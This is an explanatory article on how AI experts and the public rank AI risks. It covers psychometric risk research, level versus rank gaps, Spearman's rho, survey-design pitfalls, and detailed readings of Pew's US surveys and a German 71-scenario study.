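# How Experts and the Public Rank AI Risks

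## How two groups' rankings of the same risks are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm in many ways, such as by taking jobs, making mass surveillance cheap, spreading false information, or acting in ways people can no longer direct, correct or stop (loss of control). Since the late 2010s, survey researchers have asked both people who work on AI and the public about such harms and compared their answers. The comparison matters for policy because governments cannot act on every risk at once. If experts and the public rank the risks differently, a policy based on one group's ranking will neglect something the other group thinks urgent.

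The most useful of these studies are same-item comparisons, in which both groups rate the same risks, described in the same or nearly the same words. Even then, a finding that the public fears AI more than experts do is little evidence of whether their priorities differ. One group can be more worried about every risk on the list and still rank the risks in nearly the same order as the other. Two groups can also be equally worried on average but rank the risks differently.

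### Thirty hazards, four groups

The design is much older than AI policy. In the 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists in Oregon, studied why people accept some dangers and resist others. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they and their colleagues had members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands judge 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, smoking, food colouring and nuclear power. This began the psychometric approach, in which researchers measure perceived risk with rating scales and then try to explain it.

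*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compared three lay groups with a group of experts. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters, college students, and members of the Active Club, a service club of business and professional people. Each participant ordered 30 items from least to most risky and then rated them, giving the least risky item a 10. A rating of 200 meant that an item was 20 times as risky as the least risky one.

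The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts saw more danger than the lay groups did in electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays. Slovic presented the four rankings again in *Perception of risk* (1987), a review article in *Science*, and the nuclear result has since been the textbook case of disagreement between experts and the public. The expert ranking came from only 15 people whose work involved risk assessment, so a handful of changed answers could have moved an item several places. Later critics have emphasized this weakness.

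The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk ratings correlated with those estimates at 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, which suggests that they took "risk" to mean roughly "annual deaths". The correlations for the three lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62, so lay people were paying some attention to deaths but also to something else.

Part of the something else was the thought of a very bad year. When the researchers worked out how many deaths each lay respondent expected from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, almost 40% came out above 10,000, and more than a quarter at 100,000 or more. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. (The official numbers had troubles of their own: Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, quote a review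 committee that was certain the study had understated its margins of error.)

The rest had to do with the nature of the hazard. All four groups rated the 30 items on nine scales: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how much a person can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, how much gut-level dread it arouses, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality, and expected deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine scales.

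Yet the experts had filled in those scales much as everyone else did, and they too described nuclear power as dreaded, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. But they did not count these qualities as part of its risk. So a large part of the most famous disagreement between experts and the public was about what "risk" covers, and a fact sheet on reactor safety would not have resolved it.

Later work in this tradition reduces the scales to two dimensions. Dread risk covers lack of control, catastrophic and fatal effects, and an unfair spread of harms and benefits. Unknown risk covers whatever is new, delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to 71 short scenarios about AI's future.

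### Level gaps, rank gaps and Spearman's rho

A level gap is the difference in how worried two groups are about one risk, usually measured in percentage points. A rank gap is the difference in where each group ranks that risk among its own concerns. The invented figures below show how much the two gaps can differ.

| Risk | Public, % worried | Public rank | Experts, % worried | Expert rank | Level gap | Rank difference (d) | d² |
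|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 70 | 1 | 30 | 3 | 40 | −2 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 66 | 2 | 58 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Surveillance | 60 | 3 | 50 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 52 | 4 | 26 | 4 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Loss of control has the second-largest level gap in the table and no rank gap at all. Both groups put it last.

To express in one number how alike two orderings are, researchers use a rank correlation, most often Spearman's rho:

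ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and n is the number of items. Rho is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. In the example Σd² is 6 and n is 4, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Had the experts instead been exactly 20 points less worried than the public about each risk, rho would have been 1. (The short formula assumes that no two items tie. Where they do, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and an ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks gives rho.)

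In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study online with a more mixed group of Americans (*What makes risk acceptable*, 2016). The highest average risk rating fell from 250 to 77, so people were using far smaller numbers, but the order of the 30 hazards hardly changed. Rho between the two studies was 0.83 for risks and 0.91 for benefits. Only 33 people rated the risks in the new study, which makes the similarity in order more striking but also less certain.

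Rho has weaknesses when lists are short, as they are in AI surveys. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings have a 9 in 24 chance of a rho of 0.4 or more. Swapping two neighbouring items lowers rho from 1 to 0.8 in a list of four, but only to 0.96 in a list of seven. Sampling error can produce such swaps. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* asked both groups about seven concerns in separate surveys, with margins of error of 1.6 points for the public and 3.1 for the experts, so the order of two concerns a point or two apart is not dependable.

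In a long list, by contrast, rho can hide the one disagreement that everybody cares about. Suppose two groups put the 30 old hazards in the same order except for nuclear power, which one group ranked first and the other 20th, with the next 19 hazards each moving up a place. Rho would still be about 0.915, so readers need to see the item-by-item ranks beside the coefficient.

The comparison also uses group averages. Members of a group may agree only loosely, so few members of the public may hold "the public's ranking." Fox-Glassman and Weber measured agreement within their sample on a scale from 0 to 1 and got 0.37 for perceived risk, compared with 0.50 in the more uniform sample of 1978.

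### How a difference in method can pass for a difference in opinion

These comparisons assume that both groups answered the same question. Often the questions differed slightly, and small differences can change the answers greatly. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave a mean of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were first told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and then estimated how many die. Their mean answer was 4,800 deaths, or 6 per 100,000 cases, so the first group's estimate was more than 60 times higher.

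Experts' answers can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about, among other things, when machines would outdo people at all work. The forecast put an even chance 17 years away when researchers gave the number of years until the chance reached a stated probability, but 34 years away when they gave the probability for stated years. Forecasts differed more between tasks and occupations, though the two questions described nearly the same event. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but put an even chance of their doing so in every *occupation* 69 years later, in 2116. Grace and colleagues are not sure that this gap is purely an effect of wording, since the occupation question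 also followed several others about particular jobs.

The comparison also depends on whether respondents can choose a middle answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), an Our World in Data article, compares five recent US surveys on AI that provide a good test of this. It includes only surveys that drew their respondents at random. Opt-in online polls, which anyone can join, can be misleading. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew got 3% for the same question from its randomly recruited panel.

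In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In a telephone poll by Quinnipiac University in March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. The share of Americans with a positive view is therefore 9% or 34%, depending on the poll. The 25-point difference arises partly because Pew offered a middle answer and partly because Pew asked about feelings while Quinnipiac asked about consequences. A researcher who gave the Pew question to the public and the Quinnipiac question to experts could find a gap of that size between two groups with identical opinions.

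All five surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI, despite differences in wording. Strong feelings were mostly negative. In October 2026 the polling firm Ipsos found that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Concern is common in both parties, at 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in the Pew survey. Concern has also grown. Pew found about two concerned Americans for every excited one in 2021 and more than five by 2026, though the 2021 question included a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs".

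Survey dates are important when opinion changes this fast. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared machine learning researchers surveyed in autumn 2019 with a sample of the US public from 2018. That gap probably didn't matter then, but it would matter more now. Experts' views shift too. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

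Most AI risk surveys use prompted questions, which supply a list of risks. Open questions ask respondents to name their own, and the two kinds do not give comparable rankings. The best demonstration is a study in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave students a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with a last category for all other problems. Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures in that category. Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have put 46.8% under "other" to account for the missing branches, but the share only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Experts and laypeople alike can overlook a risk that is missing from a questionnaire, and they may worry more about a listed risk than they would have unprompted. Participants also attributed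 about 30% more failures to the same set of car faults when it appeared as two branches instead of one, so a list with separate entries for faked videos and false news might well inflate concern about misinformation.

A false gap also arises when one group judges the danger to itself and the other judges the danger to society. People tend to think they are safer than average, both as drivers and as users of consumer products. "Will you lose your job to AI?" should therefore draw less worry than "Will people lose their jobs to AI?", even from the same respondents. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024), a critique of the use of surveys in AI research, adds two other sources of distortion, the order of the questions and respondents' tendency to agree with the statements they are shown.

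In practice, a single comparison often has several of these faults. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on the question from which the Harvard one was adapted. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. The organisers had also added a qualifying phrase to the question and had people tick ranges instead of writing numbers, so nobody can say how much of the 45-point gap reflects a difference of opinion.

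### Who counts as an expert, and who replies

No register of AI experts exists, so every study compiles its own list. Usually an AI expert is someone who has published or presented AI research, but some studies recruit more broadly than others. Grace and colleagues wrote to authors from six leading research venues. Pew recruited authors and speakers from 21 conferences, which ranged from NeurIPS, a large technical meeting, to trade events such as the AI Summit New York and gatherings on ethics and government. A Pew expert may be an engineer, a lawyer or a consultant, so a difference between two studies' "experts" may be due to whom each study invited.

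For its survey of AI experts, Pew found email addresses for 7,933 people and got 1,013 usable responses, or about 13%. Responses were slow at first, so it rewrote the invitation and offered a $25 gift card. In the public survey, 91% of the panel members it approached took part, but the response rate falls to 3% when everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it is counted. The important difference is that Pew could weight the public's answers to match the known make-up of the US population. It had no comparable figures for AI experts, so it left their answers unweighted. Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the study that these answers represent only the experts who responded.

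People disagree about how much self-selection distorts survey results. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, argued that the 2023 survey of AI researchers may have been biased toward alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey sent to about 20,000 people, that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment, 5%, as the whole sample.

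That is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers produced the headline number, but it is a weaker defense of the rankings. If people who are anxious about AI in general reply more often, the ratings of every risk rise, but their order may stay the same. If the extra replies come from people with one particular worry, such as extinction or racial bias, that risk moves up the experts' list and others move down. This creates a gap between the two groups' rankings that doesn't reflect what experts as a whole believe.

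## Seven concerns put to Americans and AI experts

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked the American public and a group of AI experts how concerned they were about each of seven possible harms. The results, published in April 2025, are a good test of the measures described above because the wording was identical for both groups and because the disagreement over job loss looks very different when measured by the level gap than by the rank gap.

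Both surveys covered only U.S. residents. The 5,410 members of the public answered during one week in August 2024, and the 1,013 experts answered between mid-August and the end of October. The experts came from the 21 conferences mentioned earlier and had to confirm that their work or research related to AI. Their answers are unweighted.

Two-thirds of the experts worked at a college or university, and only about a fifth worked at a private company. Students made up 40% of the group, 40% were under 30, and about three-quarters were men. Only 18% had worked on or studied AI for less than five years.

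Pew shuffled the seven items and reversed the answer scale for some respondents, so the order of the questions should not have favoured any one harm. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "extremely concerned" to "not at all concerned", and could not answer "not sure". This makes it easier to compare the public with the experts, because the public was unsure far more often than the experts on Pew's forecasting questions.

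### Seven level gaps and seven rank gaps

People in the table are highly concerned if they answered "extremely" or "very". Each share is the sum of two rounded percentages, so it may differ by a point from the figure in Pew's own charts. As before, d is the public's rank minus the experts' rank.

| Concern | Public, % highly concerned | Public rank | Experts, % highly concerned | Expert rank | Level gap | d | d² | Level gap minus the average gap |
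|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI used to impersonate people | 78 | 1 | 65 | 2 | 13 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70 | 2 | 59 | 3 | 11 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66 | 3 | 70 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 4 | −15 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58 | 4 | 52 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| Less connection between people | 57 | 5 | 37 | 6 | 20 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
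| Job loss | 56 | 6 | 25 | 7 | 31 | −1 | 1 | 20 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55 | 7 | 55 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 9 | −11 |

The public is much more concerned about job loss than experts are, and the 31-point gap in the share who are highly concerned is by far the widest on the list. Yet job loss ranks sixth of the seven concerns for the public and last for the experts. Among the public, the share highly concerned was 22 points higher for impersonation than for job loss, and 14 points higher for the misuse of personal information.

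The squared differences add up to 18, so rho is 1 − (6 × 18)/(7 × 48), or 0.68. The two rankings are fairly similar, but with only seven items, chance can matter. Of the 5,040 ways to order seven items, 276 would match the experts' order at least this well, so two unrelated rankings would reach 0.68 about one time in 18.

Bias accounts for half of the total of 18, although it is the only item on which the two groups gave the same answer. Pew describes experts and the public as aligned on bias, and their percentages do match, at 55% each, but bias ranked fourth among the experts' concerns and last among the public's. Removing bias from the list would raise rho to 0.83, while removing job loss would leave it almost unchanged at 0.66. Rho for these seven items therefore barely reflects the disagreement over job loss, which stands out most in the percentages.

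This is because the experts' answers are much more spread out. The share of experts who were highly concerned ranges from 25% to 70% across the items, while the public's ranges from 55% to 78%. Job loss is last among experts, 12 points below the next item and 45 below their top concern. Among the public, it is one of four items within three points of each other. The rankings don't show this difference because both groups put job loss near the bottom.

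That cluster also makes the public's lower ranks unreliable. With a margin of error of 1.6 points, any of the four items could really be the public's fourth-place concern, and job loss could rank anywhere from fourth to seventh. If the four count as a tie, each takes rank 5.5, rho rises to about 0.79, and the rank gap on bias shrinks from three places to one and a half. The experts' last place for job loss is much more certain, so the rank gap on jobs could be anywhere from zero to three places.

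### Taking out the general level of worry

Averaged over the seven items, 63% of the public and 52% of the experts were highly concerned, a difference of 11 points. The last column of the table shows the gap on each item after subtracting this overall difference.

The public's greater worry about AI in general explains only about a third of the 31-point gap on job loss, leaving 20 points. After the same adjustment, the gap on human connection is nine points. The gaps on impersonation and personal information nearly disappear, which suggests that the public is more worried about these two mainly because it is more worried about AI in general. Inaccurate information and bias now have large negative gaps, so experts give them more weight, relative to their other concerns, than the public does. Pew's summary lists inaccurate information as a shared worry, and similar shares of both groups are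 worried about it, but it ranks first among the experts' concerns and third among the public's.

These remainders are more informative than rho here, but they depend on what else is on the list. If Pew had added two more economic harms with gaps as wide as the one on jobs, the average gap would have been about 15 points and the remainder for job loss about 16, even with no change in the public's priorities.

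The two surveys' combined margin of sampling error is about 3.5 points for any difference between the groups. The gaps on jobs and human connection are much larger than that, while the four-point gap on inaccurate information is only slightly larger. However, this calculation treats the experts as a random sample, when they were the one in eight who replied.

The choice of cut-off matters too. "Extremely or very concerned" is a reasonable place to draw the line, but the full results allow others:

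| Who counts as concerned about job loss | Public, % | Public rank | Experts, % | Expert rank | Level gap | Rho for all seven items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely | 28 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 0.77 |
| Extremely or very | 56 | 6 | 25 | 7 | 31 | 0.68 |
| Extremely, very or somewhat | 86 | 5 | 60 | 7 | 26 | 0.61 |

With the strictest cut-off, job loss comes last for both groups, so it has no rank gap. Its level gap is still the widest, but only slightly wider than impersonation's 19 points. With the loosest cut-off, job loss moves up to fifth for the public. Scoring the answers from 1 to 5 and averaging them avoids cut-offs and ranks the concerns in the same order as the main table for each group. The experts' average for job loss, about 2.9, is the only one in either group below the midpoint of 3.

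The public is more concerned than experts about job loss by every way of counting the responses. The two groups differ only slightly in where they rank job loss among the seven concerns, and that difference changes with the way of counting. The public clearly does not rank job loss above impersonation.

### How many jobs each group expects AI to remove

People may worry more about job loss because they think it is more likely, or because they think it would be worse. Pew's question about concern does not separate these reasons, but another question covers only what people expect to happen. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more. Among the experts, 39% expected fewer, 19% expected more and 33% thought AI would not make much difference.

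Different expectations must therefore be part of the explanation, but not all of it. At least 14% of experts expected fewer jobs without being highly concerned about job loss, since 39% expected fewer jobs and only 25% were highly concerned. Many experts also expected benefits. Of the experts Pew asked, 73% thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and 69% thought it would have a positive effect on the economy, compared with 21% of the public. Someone who believes AI will leave fewer jobs but a richer country may worry less about the jobs.

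The survey item, "AI leading to job loss", did not specify whose job, so the public's answers should not be read as fear of losing their own jobs. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes another Pew survey, of 11,004 adults, in which 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers over 20 years but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves.

Pew also asked about ten occupations. It asked half of each sample about five of them and the other half about the rest, which raises the experts' margin of error for these questions to about 4.5 points.

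| Occupation | Public, % expecting fewer jobs | Experts, % expecting fewer jobs | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Factory workers | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| Journalists | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| Software engineers | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| Musicians | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Teachers | 43 | 31 | 12 |
| Truck drivers | 33 | 62 | −29 |
| Mental health therapists | 29 | 27 | 2 |
| Medical doctors | 28 | 18 | 10 |
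| Lawyers | 23 | 38 | −15 |

In this table, the average share expecting fewer jobs is 45% among both the public and experts, although the public was more pessimistic by 25 points when the same survey asked about jobs as a whole.

Part of this comes from people who were unsure. Depending on the occupation, 13% to 26% of the public said they were unsure, compared with 2% to 6% of experts. Without them, the averages would be 55% for the public and 48% for the experts. But the gap on jobs as a whole would still be 34 points without unsure respondents, so most of the puzzle is still unexplained.

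One possible explanation is that many experts expect these occupations to shrink while others grow. The public may be less inclined to assume that new jobs will make up for the lost ones, or may answer the general question based on their overall feeling about AI. The ten occupations are also not a representative sample of the economy. Pew did not ask respondents to reconcile their answers, so its results do not show whether these explanations are right. Grace and colleagues found a similar mismatch between AI researchers' forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

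The public and the experts put eight of the ten occupations in the same order, except that the experts rank factory workers and journalists equally. The rank correlation across all ten is only moderate (rho = 0.67), mainly because truck drivers and lawyers account for three-quarters of the squared differences in rank.

The largest gap in the table is on truck driving, where experts are more pessimistic than the public, probably because they had a higher opinion of self-driving vehicles. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 51% of experts thought AI would do better than people who drive for a living at driving someone from one place to another, compared with 19% of the public.

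But confidence in AI's abilities does not always come with an expectation of job losses. The experts were also more likely than the public to think that AI would make better medical diagnoses than doctors do (41% to 26%), but they were less likely to expect fewer doctors. Equal shares of experts expected more jobs and fewer jobs for mental health therapists.

Pew has since repeated the general question about jobs with the public. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 71% of adults expected fewer jobs in June 2026, up from 64%. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. The wording was unchanged (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026), so this looks like a real shift in opinion. The pessimism is not limited to Americans. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job loss than job growth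 (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026).

None of these newer surveys included a matching group of AI experts. The public's 71% is 32 points above the experts' 39%, but the two figures are nearly two years apart, and the experts' views may have changed too. The seven concerns have no published update. The closest result is from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which found that 71% of US adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to make it more secure. This result measures expectations, while the 2024 item measured concern, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. Pew has held back some questions from both of its 2026 US surveys, so a repeat of the seven items may still appear.

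### Where experts are the gloomier group

Pew's headline finding was that experts are far more positive overall about AI than the public. 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI's effect on the country over 20 years to be positive. Pew also asked both groups about AI's likely effect on ten areas of life, again giving five to each half of the sample, and the answers show limits to the experts' optimism.

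Experts were more likely than the public to expect a negative effect in three of the ten areas: elections (61% of experts and 50% of the public), the news people get (56% and 51%) and the environment (38% and 25%). But on the environment, experts were also more likely to expect a positive effect, and 30% of the public was unsure.

When the ten areas are ranked by the share expecting a negative effect, the rank correlation (rho) between the public and the experts is about 0.71. Both groups rank elections, news and personal relationships in the top three and medical care last. Their rankings differ most on the environment, which experts place much higher, and on how people do their jobs, which the public places higher (36% of the public and 9% of experts expected a negative effect).

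This list and the list of seven concerns therefore agree on two points, although respondents gave forecasts for one and rated their concern for the other. Both groups think that AI threatens the quality of information, with experts at least as worried as the public, but the groups differ about work. The agreement between the lists is only modest support for these findings, because the same people answered both, and anything unusual about which experts replied would affect both equally.

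### Major harm, and two risks that are not on the list

In its one question about catastrophe, or something near it, Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Among the public, 35% thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 20% of the experts. The gap was wider at the other end of the scale, where 46% of experts and 18% of the public thought major harm not too likely or not at all likely.

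Half of the experts thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause major harm, as did 67% of the public. As with job loss, how worried the experts appear depends heavily on whether "somewhat likely" answers are counted.

The phrase "major harm" is also broad. A respondent might have pictured a collapse in employment, a war fought with AI weapons, or a machine that nobody could switch off. Another item was whether AI would "think on its own", which 40% of the public and 25% of experts considered extremely or very likely. This is no substitute for a question about loss of control, because an AI system might think independently in some sense and still remain under human direction. It might also do great harm while doing exactly what its owner wanted.

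The answers on major harm can't be ranked with the seven concerns, because they measure how likely people think an outcome is, while the seven items measure how concerned people are. A person who thinks a disaster is unlikely may still be extremely concerned about it. Ranked by percentage, major harm would come last for both groups, but only because its question measures something different.

Surveillance is also missing from the seven concerns. The closest item is the misuse of personal information, which could equally mean identity theft, a leaked medical record or a government watching its citizens. Pew's longer interviews with 30 of the experts suggest that the omission matters. When asked which uses of AI concerned them, one expert brought up biometric scanning at airports, and wondered where the images went and whether a traveller could really refuse to have a picture taken.

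Pew's ranking covers only the seven concerns Pew chose. If the survey had also included surveillance and loss of control, job loss might have ranked lower on the public's list or stayed where it was, and the effect on the experts' list might have been different. Finding out would require a survey that covers many more risks.

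## Seventy-one scenarios put to German adults and AI academics

Brauner and colleagues, communication researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, asked AI academics and the German public about 71 possible developments, including surveillance and loss of control, neither of which is among Pew's seven concerns. They asked separately how likely each development was and how good or bad it would be, so the results can help show whether the two groups disagree about what will happen or about what they want to happen.

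The study appeared as a preprint in December 2024, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). In a news article about the study, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, Petrova (2026) dates the survey to early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

Each scenario completes the sentence "In 10 years, AI ...", for example with "destroys many jobs" or "improves our health". Each respondent rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, chosen at random, on six-point scales for expected likelihood, personal risk, benefit, and attributed value (whether the development would be positive or negative if it came true).

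*Mapping acceptance* (Brauner, 2024), an article on the method, acknowledges that one short question about each quality measures it less reliably than several would. With several questions per quality, though, respondents could cover only a few topics. The median respondent in each group finished in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating, so the answers are closer to first reactions than to considered forecasts.

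The public sample was 1,100 adults from a commercial survey panel, selected to match the German population in age, gender, social status and region. The 119 experts came from the researchers' networks and from addresses published by journals and conferences. The researchers invited about 450 people, some of whom passed the invitation on. To count as an AI expert, a respondent needed at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year in the field. Only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while the rest chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge".

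### Averages and overall agreement

Brauner and colleagues converted the six possible answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points. A likelihood rating of 20 means that the average answer was slightly on the "will happen" side of the middle, not that the scenario has a 20% chance of happening.

| Average over all 71 scenarios | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
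| Expected likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Attributed value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts expected more of these developments to happen, and they saw less risk and more benefit in them. But even the experts rated the developments slightly negatively on average, probably in large part because the list includes AI destroying humanity, dividing society and regarding humans as a threat. A list with more medical uses would have made both groups look more positive, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the averages.

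The public tends to give higher ratings to the scenarios that experts rate higher. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings is 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value. For risk, the rank correlation (rho) across the 71 scenarios is 0.80. This is higher than the 0.68 for Pew's seven concerns, and less vulnerable to chance because the list is ten times as long.

Some of this agreement is easy to reach, however, because the list mixes scenarios that almost everyone fears with scenarios that almost nobody does. Two groups with different priorities could still both rate criminal misuse as riskier than AI with a sense of humour. Among the 20 scenarios that the public found riskiest, rho falls to 0.57. Chance affects this shorter list more, but 0.57 is probably a better guide than 0.80 to how far the groups agree about which dangers are most serious.

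The gap between the public's and the experts' risk ratings also varies widely across scenarios. For the ten scenarios that the public found riskiest, the average rating was 61 among the public and 60 among the experts. For the ten that the public found least risky, the averages were 3 and −21. The groups' ratings differed by more than 25 points on 23 scenarios, and the public saw more risk in all 23. These include self-driving cars, AI that flies aeroplanes, AI that explains its decisions and AI that helps people have better relationships. So the public's higher average comes largely from seeing risk in uses that experts consider fairly safe.

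### The riskiest scenarios

Because each expert rated only 15 scenarios, each scenario has about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 230 from the public. Individual answers varied so much that an average of 25 could easily be off by 20 points, so a gap of less than about 25 points between the groups on a single scenario may be chance. Even if the groups agreed about everything, three or four of the 71 gaps on each scale would probably be larger than 25 points.

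The table shows every scenario that was among the five riskiest for either group.

| In 10 years, AI ... | Public, risk | Public rank | Experts, risk | Expert rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 1 | 78 | 1 |
| supervises our private life | 67 | 2 | 65 | 6 |
| determines warfare | 66 | 3 | 72 | 3 |
| administers justice in legal matters | 65 | 4 | 40 | 21 |
| makes political decisions | 63 | 5 | 55 | 13 |
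| knows everything about me | 61 | 6 | 74 | 2 |
| controls what messages we receive | 56 | 9 | 65 | 5 |
| independently writes news | 50 | 14 | 70 | 4 |

Both groups have criminal misuse and warfare in their top five. The experts' other three concern the information AI has about people and the information people get through AI. The public's other three are surveillance of private life and AI taking over the work of judges and politicians.

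The contrast between the two lists is less sharp than it looks. Surveillance of private life missed the experts' top five by a fraction of a point, and only five points separate their fifth scenario from their ninth. Another 119 experts might well have ranked a different five at the top. The public's order is steadier because its averages have a margin of error of about seven points, but its first six scenarios are still within eight points of each other.

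Of the scenarios in the table, the groups disagree most clearly about AI in the courts, with a gap of 25 points in risk and 17 places in rank. They differ even more about its benefit, which the experts rated at 22 and the public at −26. The public also saw more risk than the experts in AI conducting diplomacy, running companies and deciding about people's deaths, by 24 to 27 points each. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but their similarity suggests that the public is particularly uneasy about AI holding authority. There are exceptions, such as AI deciding who is hired, promoted and fired, which the public rated at 58 for risk and the experts at 56.

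Petrova describes an exploratory analysis in the published article that suggests the same thing. It sorted the scenarios into supportive systems, such as health monitoring and city planning, and autonomous systems that make political decisions or determine warfare. Both groups' ratings showed this division, but the public was more inclined to treat the autonomous systems as one large threat.

### Disputes about fact and disputes about value

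Better evidence may settle factual disputes, such as whether a development will happen, but whether that development would be welcome is a question of values that evidence alone will not settle.

The German ratings help separate disagreements about what is likely from disagreements about what is good, because the public's views on the two had little to do with each other. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) analysed ratings from the same 1,100 German adults. Across the 71 scenarios, perceived risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the variation in value, and expected likelihood had no significant relation to it. Among the experts, likelihood and value were weakly correlated (0.27), with developments they liked seeming a little more likely to them, so the two kinds of disagreement are harder to separate in their ratings.

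With 25 points as the cut-off for a real difference, the 71 scenarios divide as follows.

| | Similar value | Different value |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar likelihood** | 25 scenarios, including surveillance of private life, warfare and political decisions | 14 scenarios, including job destruction, surveillance in public and AI in the courts |
| **Different likelihood** | 17 scenarios, including loss of control, conscious AI and AI-written news | 15 scenarios, including the destruction of humanity, favouritism towards some groups, and job creation |

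The cut-off is rough, and with so few expert ratings, some of the 25 apparent agreements must be real differences. But disputes about fact (32 scenarios) are about as common as disputes about value (29), and 15 scenarios involve both.

| In 10 years, AI ... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts | Value, public | Value, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 | −34 | 3 |
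| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −46 | −51 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 | −51 | −67 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 55 | 71 | 46 | 62 | −22 | −51 |
| independently writes news | 56 | 81 | 50 | 70 | −23 | −39 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 67 | 38 | 62 | −33 | −59 |

#### Job loss

Both groups thought AI would probably destroy many jobs, and they gave this almost the same risk rating, but they disagreed about whether it would be bad. The public gave it a value of −34, while the experts were neutral at +3. The two groups' rankings of job destruction are 2 places apart by risk (18th for the public and 16th for the experts) and 19 places apart by value, ranked from worst to best (22nd for the public and 41st for the experts).

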